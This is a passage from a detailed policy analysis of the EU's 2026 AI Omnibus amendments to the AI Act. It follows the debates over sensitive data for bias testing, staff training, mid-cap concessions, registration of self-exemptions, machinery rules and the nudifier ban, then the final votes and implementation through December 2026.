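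Critics objected that many more organisations would have a reason to collect data that could do serious harm if leaked or misused. For example, a supermarket that asks applicants about their ethnicity to check for bias creates a file that a prejudiced manager might open. Equinet and ENNHRI generally endorsed the wider permission, but feared it would normalise collecting sensitive data without ensuring that anyone used the data to reduce discrimination. They thought that collecting such data could be legitimate both to develop a system and to audit one later, but that a company should have to justify each purpose separately.

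According to Niestadt, BEUC objected to extending the permission to all AI systems, whereas CCIA Europe welcomed it. The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle because no list of high-risk uses can include every system that might harm people, and undetected bias may endanger more people than the test itself. But for systems outside the high-risk class, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the bias could have sufficiently serious effects. The bank's fraud software would probably qualify, since a blocked account can leave someone unable to pay rent, but a program that recommends films probably would not.

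They also asked for examples, which neither the proposal nor the staff document gave, and for clearer drafting. The Commission had written that the rules for high-risk systems "may apply" to other systems, which left it unclear whether companies would be required to look for bias or only allowed to.

### "Necessary" and "strictly necessary"

The Commission also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems, and used "necessary and proportionate" for the others. The AI Act defines none of these terms. Broadly, a company that relies on necessity must show that it could not reasonably achieve its purpose less intrusively. Strict necessity leaves less room for convenience, so the company must show that the alternatives are inadequate and that it uses data on as few people, and for as short a time, as the test allows.

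The company that makes the hiring tool could start by testing it on 500 pairs of invented CVs, identical except for names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. If the tool ranks one set lower, the company has found a bias without knowing any real person's ethnicity. The company would find it hard to justify skipping this step under a test of strict necessity. If the invented CVs show no bias, but rejected applicants keep complaining, the cause may be a combination of schools, postcodes and career paths that only real applications contain. Real data might then be strictly necessary, though perhaps only from a sample of past applicants.

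Under the looser standard, the company could more easily argue that real data would be quicker and more reliable from the start. But the Commission kept the separate condition that real data can be used only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, so the two standards differ less than they seem to. Equinet and ENNHRI also thought the words "as appropriate" weakened the whole list of safeguards.

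A demanding standard may also lead small companies to decide that checking for ethnic bias is too legally risky and not do it, particularly if the law doesn't require it. Guidance with worked examples would probably do more to prevent this than removing one word.

The critics largely prevailed on this point. The EDPB and EDPS recommended a strict necessity standard for every provider and deployer, and the Council restored it in its March mandate. SCL's *European Parliament agrees position on AI Act changes* reports that Parliament also wanted safeguards to limit such processing of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary. The final law kept the standard, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

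### The duty to train staff

William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes Article 4 of the 2024 Act, which requires providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent" that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. How well they must understand it depends on their existing knowledge, the context and who the system affects. This duty had applied since February 2025, so the Commission was proposing to repeal a rule already in force. That makes "rollback" a fairer description of this change than of the delay to the high-risk rules.

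In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission wanted to encourage training instead of requiring it, because it considered the duty in Article 4 "unspecified". The bill kept the separate training duty for people who oversee high-risk systems but postponed it. If Article 4 had disappeared in the summer of 2026, employers using high-risk hiring tools could have gone without any training duty under the Act until December 2027.

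The remaining duty would also have covered fewer people, only those overseeing high-risk systems. It would not have covered a council clerk who uses a chatbot to draft letters about benefits, even though a letter with an invented deadline could cost a claimant money. Article 4 gives the council a reason to teach the clerk that chatbots make such mistakes.

Equinet and ENNHRI warned that untrained staff in recruitment, benefits offices and other public services might fail to recognise risks to people's rights. They argued the change would move responsibility from companies that profit from AI to public authorities that are often short of money. The EDPB and EDPS thought merely encouraging training would defeat the purpose of the rule. They said that if legislators wanted governments to promote training, they should add that duty to the existing one.

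The Commission reasonably criticized Article 4's staff training duty as vague. A company can't easily tell whether an hour-long video is enough training for a recruiter, or whether a cleaner who uses a robotic floor scrubber needs training at all. Article 4 sets no measurable standard, and the AI Act's list of specific fines omits it, so penalties depend largely on national law. Equinet and ENNHRI were therefore too generous in calling the duty clear and enforceable.

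The duty's vagueness is a reason to explain it, however, and the EDPB and EDPS proposed that the Commission and regulators issue guidance on how to comply. Parliament's amendments of 26 March also asked for practical guidance, but weakened the duty to supporting staff's AI literacy. The guidance is a sensible answer to the complaint that nobody knows what the rule requires, but the weaker duty gives an inspector little to enforce. A company that offers one optional course could claim to have supported literacy, even if nobody attended.

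The training duty is also where the bill's estimated savings and the critics' concerns conflict most directly. Ending the duty accounted for more than half of the estimated savings, while legislators gave up almost none of them by keeping the public record of exemptions. But some of the money companies spend on training is useful, and the Commission did not estimate how many mistakes the training prevents.

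### Lighter duties for small mid-caps

The Commission proposed giving small mid-caps, which have up to 749 employees, most of the concessions that the 2024 Act gives to companies with fewer than 250. These include a simplified form for technical documentation and lower maximum fines. The Commission also proposed letting all small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management, which the Act allowed only for firms with fewer than ten employees, as Morrison Foerster notes.

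The Commission's argument concerned growing companies. A firm with 249 employees may face rules written for multinationals once it hires one more person. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a comparison of the negotiating texts from 8 May, reproduces the Commission's recital describing mid-caps as fast-growing and innovative, but with administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms. Raising the threshold to 750 employees gives growing firms more time, but they face the same problem when they reach it.

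The EDPB and EDPS objected that a company's headcount may be a poor measure of the harm its AI system can do, because even a small company's software can be used on many people. For example, a company with 40 employees could sell a hiring tool that ranks five million applicants a year, while a manufacturer with 5,000 employees might build one for its own use and rank 3,000. The smaller company's mistake could affect far more people, yet that company would have simpler paperwork and a lower maximum fine. In the opinion's press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026), the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, welcomed simplified procedures to support small firms, so the objection was to using size as a measure of risk, not to helping them.

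Equinet and ENNHRI also wanted safeguards to depend on risk. They did not include this among their main recommendations, but warned that concessions based on size could have systemic effects because small companies and mid-caps together make up the overwhelming majority of European firms. Parliament used almost the same fact to argue for the concessions, adding to the recital that 99.8% of EU companies are small or medium-sized.

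The new mid-cap category adds few companies. If 99.8% of companies already qualify as small or medium-sized, mid-caps can account for no more than 0.2%, and the Commission expected only 1,250 of them to benefit. The objection applies more strongly to the concessions smaller firms already had and to the wider option of simplified quality management.

These changes would not have exempted small companies from the requirements for high-risk systems, but a shorter technical file could leave an equality body with less to examine. The effect depends largely on what the Commission leaves out of the simplified form, which it has to design. Omitting repetitive descriptions of a company's organisation would probably do little harm, but omitting test results for different groups would make discrimination harder to prove.

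Legislators could have based the concessions on how many people a system assesses rather than on the company's headcount, which is a poor measure of risk but easy to check. Doing so would answer the objection, but it would be hard to apply before a product's first sale, when nobody knows how many customers it will have.

### The letter of 15 April

On 15 April, with trilogue negotiations about to begin, 41 signatories of EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026) asked the Commission, Parliament and the Council to reject the whole bill. All 41 are organisations or research groups, although the letter describes them as organisations and experts. They include Access Now, Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch, the European Network Against Racism and the Polish Panoptykon Foundation.

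The signatories repeated the objections to the missing impact assessment and to Parliament's changes for products. On rights bodies, they cited the statement by Equinet and ENNHRI and criticised all three institutions for restricting these bodies' direct requests for documents. They did not mention sensitive data, staff training or small mid-caps.

EDRi and the other signatories welcomed the decision by both Parliament and the Council to restore registration, including for providers that exempt their own systems. But they objected that the public entries would omit the countries where a system was available and the reason for its exemption, and asked for the full 2024 requirements. Parliament's version would still have required providers to give part of the reason for an exemption, by naming the condition in Article 6(3) on which they relied.

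In *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026), Amnesty International saw encouraging signs that Parliament and the Council were resisting some of the most harmful changes, but said the restored registration duty had been weakened.

Only some of the critics wanted to reject the bill. BEUC and CDT Europe, which had signed the letter on product laws a week earlier, did not sign this one, which called for rejection. EDRi and Access Now signed both, so they were asking negotiators both to repair the bill and to abandon it. Those requests are compatible if repair is the second choice, as EDRi had said in February. But making both requests made it easy for negotiators to accept a few repairs and ignore the call for rejection.

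Rejection was very unlikely because Parliament had approved its position by a huge majority less than three weeks before, and the Council agreed with it on the delay. Rejection would also have had drawbacks that the signatories did not discuss. The rules for hiring tools would have started before the standards were ready. The EU would also have lost the proposed ban on "nudifier" apps and the wider permission to test for bias, which Equinet, ENNHRI and the data protection authorities had supported in principle.

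## May to July 2026: the final law measured against the critics' demands

By the time 41 groups asked the negotiators in April to reject the bill, Parliament and the Council had already chosen the same start dates for the high-risk rules. They still disagreed about products. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, and the Council did not.

### How the talks stalled over products

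By 23 April, the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Germany sided with Parliament. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised at the Hannover trade fair that month to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions. A spokesperson for the German manufacturer Siemens wanted the reform to end "double regulation" (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, 2026).

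The negotiators met on 28 April and stopped without a deal early the next morning, after about twelve hours. Foo (2026) reported in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* that the obstacle was the demand to exempt industries that already had product safety rules. According to Table.Media, the negotiators also disagreed on the details of the proposed ban on "nudifier" apps.

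Parliament's side was divided. Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats warned that a complete move to Section B would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to explore alternatives with the Council. Arba Kokalari, the EPP rapporteur, replied that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate and that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy. Greens/EFA gave their own account of the closed meeting in *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*. They accused Kokalari of delaying for hours and said that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president, had proposed the two-week break. They also alleged that Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had given the orders.

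Manufacturers wanted the exemption, but they and many other companies also needed the delay to become law before 2 August, so the EPP could not hold out indefinitely.

### The deal of 7 May

In the early hours of 7 May, the negotiators agreed to move machinery to Section B and keep the other eleven product laws in Section A. In exchange, Parliament obtained a procedure for removing duplicate requirements from those eleven, a clearer definition of "safety component" and a promise of guidance for manufacturers.

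Industry was only partly satisfied. DigitalEurope applauded the change for machinery but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for makers of medical devices (Bracy, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). CCIA Europe considered the delay the "bare minimum". BEUC was relieved that toys and medical devices would stay directly under the Act, but its *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) objected to the exemption for machinery and to the powers the Commission would gain.

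Most summaries of the deal come from campaigners, law firms or the institutions' press offices, and several get details wrong. This comparison uses the Official Journal text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Not every critic made every demand.

| Demand | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start the high-risk rules on time | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems | Refused |
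| Keep registration of self-exemptions, with all nine items | Duty kept, with seven items | Mostly granted |
| Keep all Section A products directly under the Act | Machinery moves; eleven laws stay, but the Commission can limit some duties | Mostly granted |
| Allow sensitive data only where strictly necessary | Strict necessity applies to everyone, but many more organisations may use the data | Granted |
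| Let rights bodies demand documents directly | Requests go through the market surveillance authority; powers under other laws remain | Mostly refused |
| Keep the duty to ensure staff understand AI | Companies must support training, with no set level | Partly granted |
| Don't base concessions on company size | Small mid-caps get simpler documentation and lower caps on most fines | Refused |
| Keep fundamental rights impact assessments | Kept, with optional references to data protection assessments | Granted |
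| Give people better remedies | Articles 85 and 86 unchanged | Refused |

### Registration with fewer public details

The law keeps the registration duty in Article 49(2) but deletes two items from the list of required information, the short summary of the provider's grounds (point 7) and the list of member states where the system is available (point 9). In a recital, the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which is much closer to the critics' argument than to the Commission's view that the duty was an unjustified burden.

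ECNL wrote that the deal strips the database of the justification for an exemption. This slightly overstates the change, because a provider must still name the condition it relies on, though it need not explain why it thinks the condition applies.

The missing list of countries may matter more. If a Polish trade union found an exempted CV-screening tool in the database, it would not be able to tell whether Polish employers could buy it. Polish inspectors could not use the database to list the exempted systems on the Polish market. The February letter's signatories had wanted to compare the number of exemptions between countries, which the new entries don't allow.

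### Machinery and the other products

For high-risk machinery, the AI Act now applies only through the few articles that cover Section B products. Article 6(1) still classifies these systems as high-risk, but the duties that normally follow no longer apply directly. Table.Media incorrectly summarised the change as meaning that they would no longer automatically count as high-risk.

The Commission must write those duties into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament's March version neither required the Commission to act nor set a deadline. It also left out the AI Act's provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, which the new rules must reflect. But it would have made the basic AI requirements part of product law even if the Commission did nothing, and the final law has no such fallback.

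In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, European trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the rules for machinery will remain unsettled until 2028, and that letting manufacturers choose to follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime is no substitute for binding law.

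The period without AI-specific rules for forklifts is less of a disadvantage than it sounds, because the high-risk rules for toys and medical devices won't start before August 2028 either. If the Commission is on time, the forklift's maker will have to build in logging at the same time as other manufacturers. If it is late, as it was with its guidelines on high-risk systems, forklifts will still have no AI-specific rules when those for lifts take effect.

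The loss of the employer's duties is clearer. The Commission must carry over requirements for the machine and its manufacturer, but the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which contains the employer's duties. The German Trade Union Confederation's warning in March was right on this point. National employment law may cover some of these duties.

For the eleven laws that remain in Section A, a new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to identify by 2 August 2027 where sectoral law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. The Commission can then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. BEUC feared this would allow further deregulation. But the overall level of protection must not fall, and the Commission cannot use this power to limit the duties in Article 26. A hospital with the X-ray tool would therefore still have to monitor it, a duty the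 doctors had worried about in March.

The Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the Commission will make these changes through implementing acts, but the law provides for delegated acts. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months, so critics of a particular exemption can lobby either institution.

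### What counts as a safety component

A narrower definition of "safety component" can remove a product's AI from the high-risk rules without moving any law between sections. Under the 2024 Act, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new law keeps both tests but defines a safety function as an intended purpose of preventing or reducing such risks. It also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control.

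EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with eight partners, warns that companies could present risky systems as optimisation tools. A recital lets the provider determine the system's purpose, but Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for such tools if a system's failure would endanger health and safety. An AI brake sold as a "comfort feature" would therefore still be covered. Mislabelling is a greater risk with gradual harms, such as those from software that sets an exhausting pace of work, because it is harder to say that the software has failed.

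Another change removes some products from the high-risk rules altogether, probably including some connected devices. For instance, if a product needs an outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals, that assessment no longer counts towards classifying its AI as high-risk. The 5Rights Foundation worried that the new definition might leave gaps for toys, although a chatbot that gave a child dangerous instructions could arguably meet the test of endangering health.

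### The delay and the exemption for older systems

Parliament and the Council adopted the delay they had both wanted since March. It is sixteen months for Annex III systems, although EDRi and ECNL both put it at fifteen.

In April, BEUC's *Next steps AI Omnibus* (2026) asked that any delay be unconditional and non-renewable. The fixed dates make the delay unconditional, but no law can stop a later legislature from extending it again. BEUC also opposed the longer exemption for systems already on the market, but the legislators kept it, so a tool like Alba's would still escape the high-risk rules.

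Consumer groups did better on AI-generated content. Makers of existing generative systems must start marking their output by 2 December 2026, two months earlier than the Commission proposed and one month later than Parliament wanted. The Council announced this as a three-month grace period, but it runs for four months from 2 August.

### Sensitive data and rights bodies

The new Article 4a lets companies use sensitive data to correct bias only where this is "strictly necessary", and under all the conditions of the 2024 Act. It also keeps Parliament's limits on which biases can justify such use by deployers or for systems outside the high-risk class. Organisations in these cases have no obligation to look for bias, which settles an ambiguity the data protection authorities had criticised.

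BEUC's description of the result as "uncontrolled processing" ignores those conditions. EDRi's objection is better. It argues that regulators will struggle to detect misuse in systems that most of the Act does not cover. The timing is also awkward, because Article 4a is in a chapter that already applies. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore use sensitive data now, although its duty to check for bias starts in December 2027. The legislators intended this gap to give companies time to prepare.

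Rights bodies lost direct access to documents under the AI Act. The market surveillance authority must obtain missing documents for them "without undue delay", but the law sets no fixed deadline. By contrast, the AI Office has at most four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request. The legislators kept the Commission's wider scope, so requests are no longer limited to Annex III systems. EDRi expects the extra step to slow oversight of police and migration systems, where rights bodies often have the most reason to request documents.

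### Training, company size and impact assessments

On staff training, the legislators adopted something close to Parliament's version, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Under the lower caps, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules falls from €15 million to €3 million for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million. The final law keeps Parliament's exception for banned practices. The simplified quality management system is open to small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies, but not to mid-caps. EDRi notes that the size limits might rise to 1,000 employees and a turnover of €200 million.

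The final law keeps the fundamental rights impact assessment, which EDRi and ECNL report some companies wanted to abolish. Under the new law, a deployer "may" include references to a data protection assessment where it already covers the same point, as ECNL had recommended. *The AI Omnibus*, which Naranjo (2026) wrote for the campaign group Liberties, incorrectly describes these references as mandatory. A city council using the hiring tool must still assess risks unrelated to personal data.

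The final law does not include the improvements CDT Europe wanted to the complaint procedure and the right to an explanation. It does keep a version of the duty Parliament wanted to place on model suppliers, and backs it with fines. That duty should help the maker of a hiring tool write the test reports that a rejected applicant might later need.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The most popular addition to the bill was a ban on AI tools that generate sexualised images, which was unrelated to simplification. In what BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the Grok scandal, people used the AI tool on Elon Musk's platform X to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and children. A coalition led by the 5Rights Foundation asked legislators in February to ban such tools. In *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026), the Greens/EFA group says it initiated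 the ban in Parliament.

From 2 December 2026, Article 5 bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. How the ban works depends on who is involved:

- A company may not sell an app intended for undressing people in photos without their consent.
- The maker of a general image generator breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, and the maker lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.
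- A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

Breaches of the ban carry the Act's highest fines, as Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports. The Act counts only professional users as deployers, so it does not cover a teenager at home who uses AI to make a nude image from a classmate's photo. Criminal law has to deal with such cases, though the AI Act makes the tool harder to find.

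BEUC had "cautiously" welcomed the ban in March and by June called it welcome but "long overdue". EDRi and its partners agreed that the harms were severe but thought the ban too broad. They feared companies would block lawful content to protect themselves, which would harm sex workers and consenting adults and restrict sexual health information. They also objected to holding a company liable merely because someone had tricked or modified its general-purpose system.

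The final wording partly addresses the worry about excessive filtering, since it requires reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones and exempts consensual material. But under a recital, companies should anticipate ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification, which would include a cleverly worded prompt. Blocking all nudity is the easiest way to be safe, so the worry remains plausible. The recitals expressly allow security testers to check whether a system generates child abuse material, but contain no equivalent for intimate images of adults, so testers may have to work with invented faces or consenting volunteers.

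EDRi's other objection was procedural. EDRi wanted legislators to use the yearly review of banned practices that Article 112 of the Act already provides for, with proper consultation of the people affected. That would have been slower, because the Commission would still have had to propose a law afterwards. The critics did not all agree on this. In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, AlgorithmWatch, one of the eight partners, had called for a ban on AI that can create sexual deepfakes.

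### The June call to vote the bill down

Before Parliament's final vote, EDRi published the joint analysis with Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19, Danes je nov dan, ECNL, Lafede and Politiscope. The groups acknowledged that legislators had stopped "one major rollback", the end of registration, but urged members of Parliament to reject the bill anyway and not to present "limited damage control as victories".

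The nine groups opposed the final law as a whole mainly because of the precedent it set. They wrote that if companies can reopen a law before it applies, implementation becomes a second round of legislation in which safeguards are always negotiable. They expected the same tactics in the dispute over the Data Omnibus. This argument doesn't depend on how bad any single amendment is, so the groups could welcome several outcomes and still oppose the whole.

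The critics were less convincing when they argued that timely guidance and properly funded authorities would have given companies more certainty than a delay. That was a good argument in November 2025, but by June 2026 the original deadline was only weeks away, which left too little time to provide that guidance and funding.

The nine groups thought the bill made the Act more complicated by relying on future standards and treating sectors differently. The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, also doubted that the bill simplified it, later calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

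### The final votes

Member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May. Parliament's two committees followed on 2 June, by 93 votes to 4 with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). On 16 June the plenary approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's roll-call data give this breakdown:

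| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Change in votes for since March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 167 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 | +13 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 | −63 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 | −61 |
| Renew Europe | 57 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 | −3 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 | −25 |
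| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | −1 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 | −6 |

Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, largely because of groups that wanted more simplification, not because members had come to agree with the critics. Agence Europe reports that the Patriots, the ECR and Europe of Sovereign Nations, which all thought the bill simplified too little, cast 135 of the 174 abstentions. In *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification*, the ECR called the package too cautious and complained that it risked giving the Commission more power. A Patriots motion to reject the deal failed by 468 votes to 135.

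The call to vote the bill down had little visible effect. Votes against rose only from 45 to 57, and six of those came from the Patriots. Among the Greens, votes against fell from seven to two, although abstentions rose from three to nine. French members were an exception, with only seven of the 73 who voted supporting the bill. Szczepanski's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained alongside the right.

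The Council adopted the law on 29 June at a meeting of employment and social affairs ministers in Luxembourg (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

### How much of this campaigners achieved

ECNL credits civil society with stopping the Commission's plan to end registration. Parliament and the Council both restored the duty within weeks of the February letter, which is consistent with that claim, but the EU's data protection authorities had opposed the plan three weeks before it was sent. EDRi writes that the plan "did not survive the trilogue", but both institutions had rejected the plan before those talks began.

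The campaigners probably helped. Their letter proposed a single, easy change, and Parliament's rapporteurs listed EDRi and Access Now among the contributors to their report. But there is no evidence that a government or political group changed its position because of them. The demand they pressed hardest, to keep all nine items of information, failed.

The data protection authorities have a stronger claim than the civil society groups to credit for the changes on sensitive data. They had accepted wider use of such data but recommended a strict necessity test for everyone, and the final law includes both. ECNL had opposed any wider use. The authorities had also suggested that documents should be sent to rights bodies "without undue delay", and Article 77 uses that phrase. But official status did not guarantee success, since Equinet and ENNHRI, whose members are also public bodies, wanted direct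 access and did not get it.

Medical devices and toys stayed directly under the Act mainly because the Council refused to move them. Parliament had voted for the move by a large majority, so the letters from doctors, hospitals and consumer groups had not persuaded most of its members. The letters may have strengthened the governments' resolve or given Benifei and others arguments to use in the negotiations. Machinery had a more powerful advocate, the German government, and was the only product group that Parliament succeeded in moving.

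The 5Rights Foundation's claim to have helped secure the deepfake ban is plausible, because its coalition asked for almost exactly what legislators adopted. But by then the Grok images had angered the public, and legislators could support a ban without giving up the delay or any of the concessions to industry.

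## August to December 2026: guidance, standards and the next EU proposals

Most of the AI Act, but not its high-risk rules, began to apply on 2 August 2026. Supporters of delaying those rules had promised that companies would have guidance and standards by the new dates. *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, gives the same reason for the delay. Critics had warned that it would lead to further delays. By early December the new dates had not changed, but much of the promised guidance and standards was late again.

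| Tool | Earlier target | State by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft since 19 May; final version promised by the end of the year |
| Standard on quality management | April 2025, then August 2025 | Published in October 2026 |
| Other standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | Still in development in October |
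| Template for the fundamental rights impact assessment | 2026 | Draft; comments open until 15 January 2027 |
| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | New deadline of 2 August 2027 |

The target for the template comes from a list of planned guidance that the Commission announced in December 2025, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The list also included guidelines on incident reporting, simplified quality management and how companies that build on one another's AI share responsibility. In May the Commission was still preparing the guidelines on shared responsibility.

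The voluntary code on marking AI-generated content did arrive on time. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that the final version was ready by June, and the duties it supports began in August. A code on labels is easier to write than a standard on training data, and the standards bodies had already missed two deadlines, so the code's timing may not show that officials work faster towards a fixed deadline.

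### The draft guidelines on self-exemption

The Commission published its draft guidelines twelve days after the political deal on the Omnibus. It later extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects national authorities to use them as a starting point, so a company that classifies its system differently will need to document good reasons.

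The draft mostly favours the critics. The Commission reads the four conditions for self-exemption narrowly, and a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", according to a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Several people whom FRA interviewed had relied on the argument that a person takes the final decision. Human involvement can still help a provider show that a system's task is narrow or preparatory.

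According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission treats analysing and filtering job applications as one high-risk activity if the result may restrict access to jobs. The maker of the CV-screening tool therefore could not claim that its software only analyses CVs while the employer does the filtering. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* describes a related rule against designing systems to avoid the requirements. It also covers AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

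The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also classifies a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Forbidding recruitment uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote them. This could bring many general-purpose assistants into the high-risk class, so their makers have an obvious reason to want a less strict final version.

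The Commission leaves classification to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities, so the guidelines' effect still depends on someone checking those classifications. The guidelines do make the public register more useful. For example, a trade union lawyer who finds a ranking tool registered as a "preparatory task" could cite the Commission's interpretation to challenge that classification.

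### Standards and the Ombudsman's request

The quality management standard published in October was the only standard finished so far, according to an implementation timeline that Parliament's research service updated on 21 October. Companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply only once the Official Journal cites it. Standards on harder questions, such as accuracy, were still in development.

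The Commission's original bill gave companies six months to prepare for the rules on hiring tools and twelve months for those on products. If companies need that long, the standards for hiring tools must be ready by 2 June 2027 and those for products by 2 August 2027. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the key standards by the end of 2026, so a delay of up to five months would still leave companies enough time. That target is already twenty months later than the original one.

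The process for writing the standards is also in dispute. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry after a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). Anjinho asked the European Commission how it reviews the drafting, how transparent the process is and who can take part. The Commission stressed in its reply that recognised standards bodies develop the standards at its request.

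CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, yet their committees will largely decide what the Act's vague terms, such as "sufficiently representative" data, mean in practice. On 27 November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that write the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request may conflict with the pressure to finish quickly, because publishing drafts and answering outside comments takes time. But a standard that only industry experts have seen before publication is more likely to be challenged later.

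### Authorities, templates and the database

The delay has produced a clearer benefit for public bodies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office has drafted a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment with input from FRA. An accompanying note explains who must carry out an assessment and when. The Commission invited deployers to test the template, which will be compulsory once it is final. If it is ready by the middle of 2027, a city council that buys the CV-screening tool will have five months to learn it. Under the original timetable, the council would have had to meet its duty from August 2026 without a template.

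Progress on supervision is harder to judge. Governments had until August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities. In June 2026 their representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates national enforcement, were still discussing progress in setting them up, according to Digital Watch. Uuk reports that by November they were comparing experiences of market surveillance, so at least some authorities had started work. Under the draft guidelines, companies unsure about classification should consult these authorities or the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's helpline for questions about the Act.

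Rights bodies depend on the same authorities, because the Omnibus routes their document requests through those authorities. An equality body in a country without a functioning authority cannot easily use its right under the AI Act to request documents. Even where the authority exists, there may be little to request before December 2027.

The public database cannot yet show how often companies exempt themselves either. Legislators postponed Article 6, under which companies exempt themselves, but not the duty to register those exemptions, so in practice providers have no exemption to register before 2 December 2027. The Commission will have to finish its guidelines on self-exemption without the evidence that registration should supply, and it may be 2028 before anyone can use the entries to test the February letter's predictions.

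### The bans on sexual deepfakes

The new bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images have applied since 2 December 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It is too early to know how authorities will enforce them.

The maker of an image generator must now judge for itself which safeguards are "reasonable", whereas legislators gave makers of hiring tools sixteen more months, partly because similarly vague terms in the high-risk rules needed standards first. The difference is defensible, because the ban covers a narrow and severe harm while the high-risk rules impose a long list of technical duties. Still, legislators have shown that they will apply a vague rule without a standard when they consider the harm urgent.

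### The late Advisory Forum

The AI Act gives civil society one formal role in its implementation, through the Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the AI Board. Applications to join closed in September 2025. In a letter of 29 April 2026 to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, 30 organisations and five individuals complained that they did not know who had been selected or when the Forum would meet. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* lists BEUC, CDT Europe, EDRi and the European Disability Forum among the signatories.

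They objected that the AI Office and the AI Board were discussing high-risk classification and fundamental rights duties mostly between themselves. Outsiders needed contacts, inside knowledge and a presence near Brussels to contribute, and groups working with the people most at risk from AI often lack these. These groups also could not plan staff time or funding around a body with no timetable. The critics added that the Forum could have advised on changes to the Act and on its schedule.

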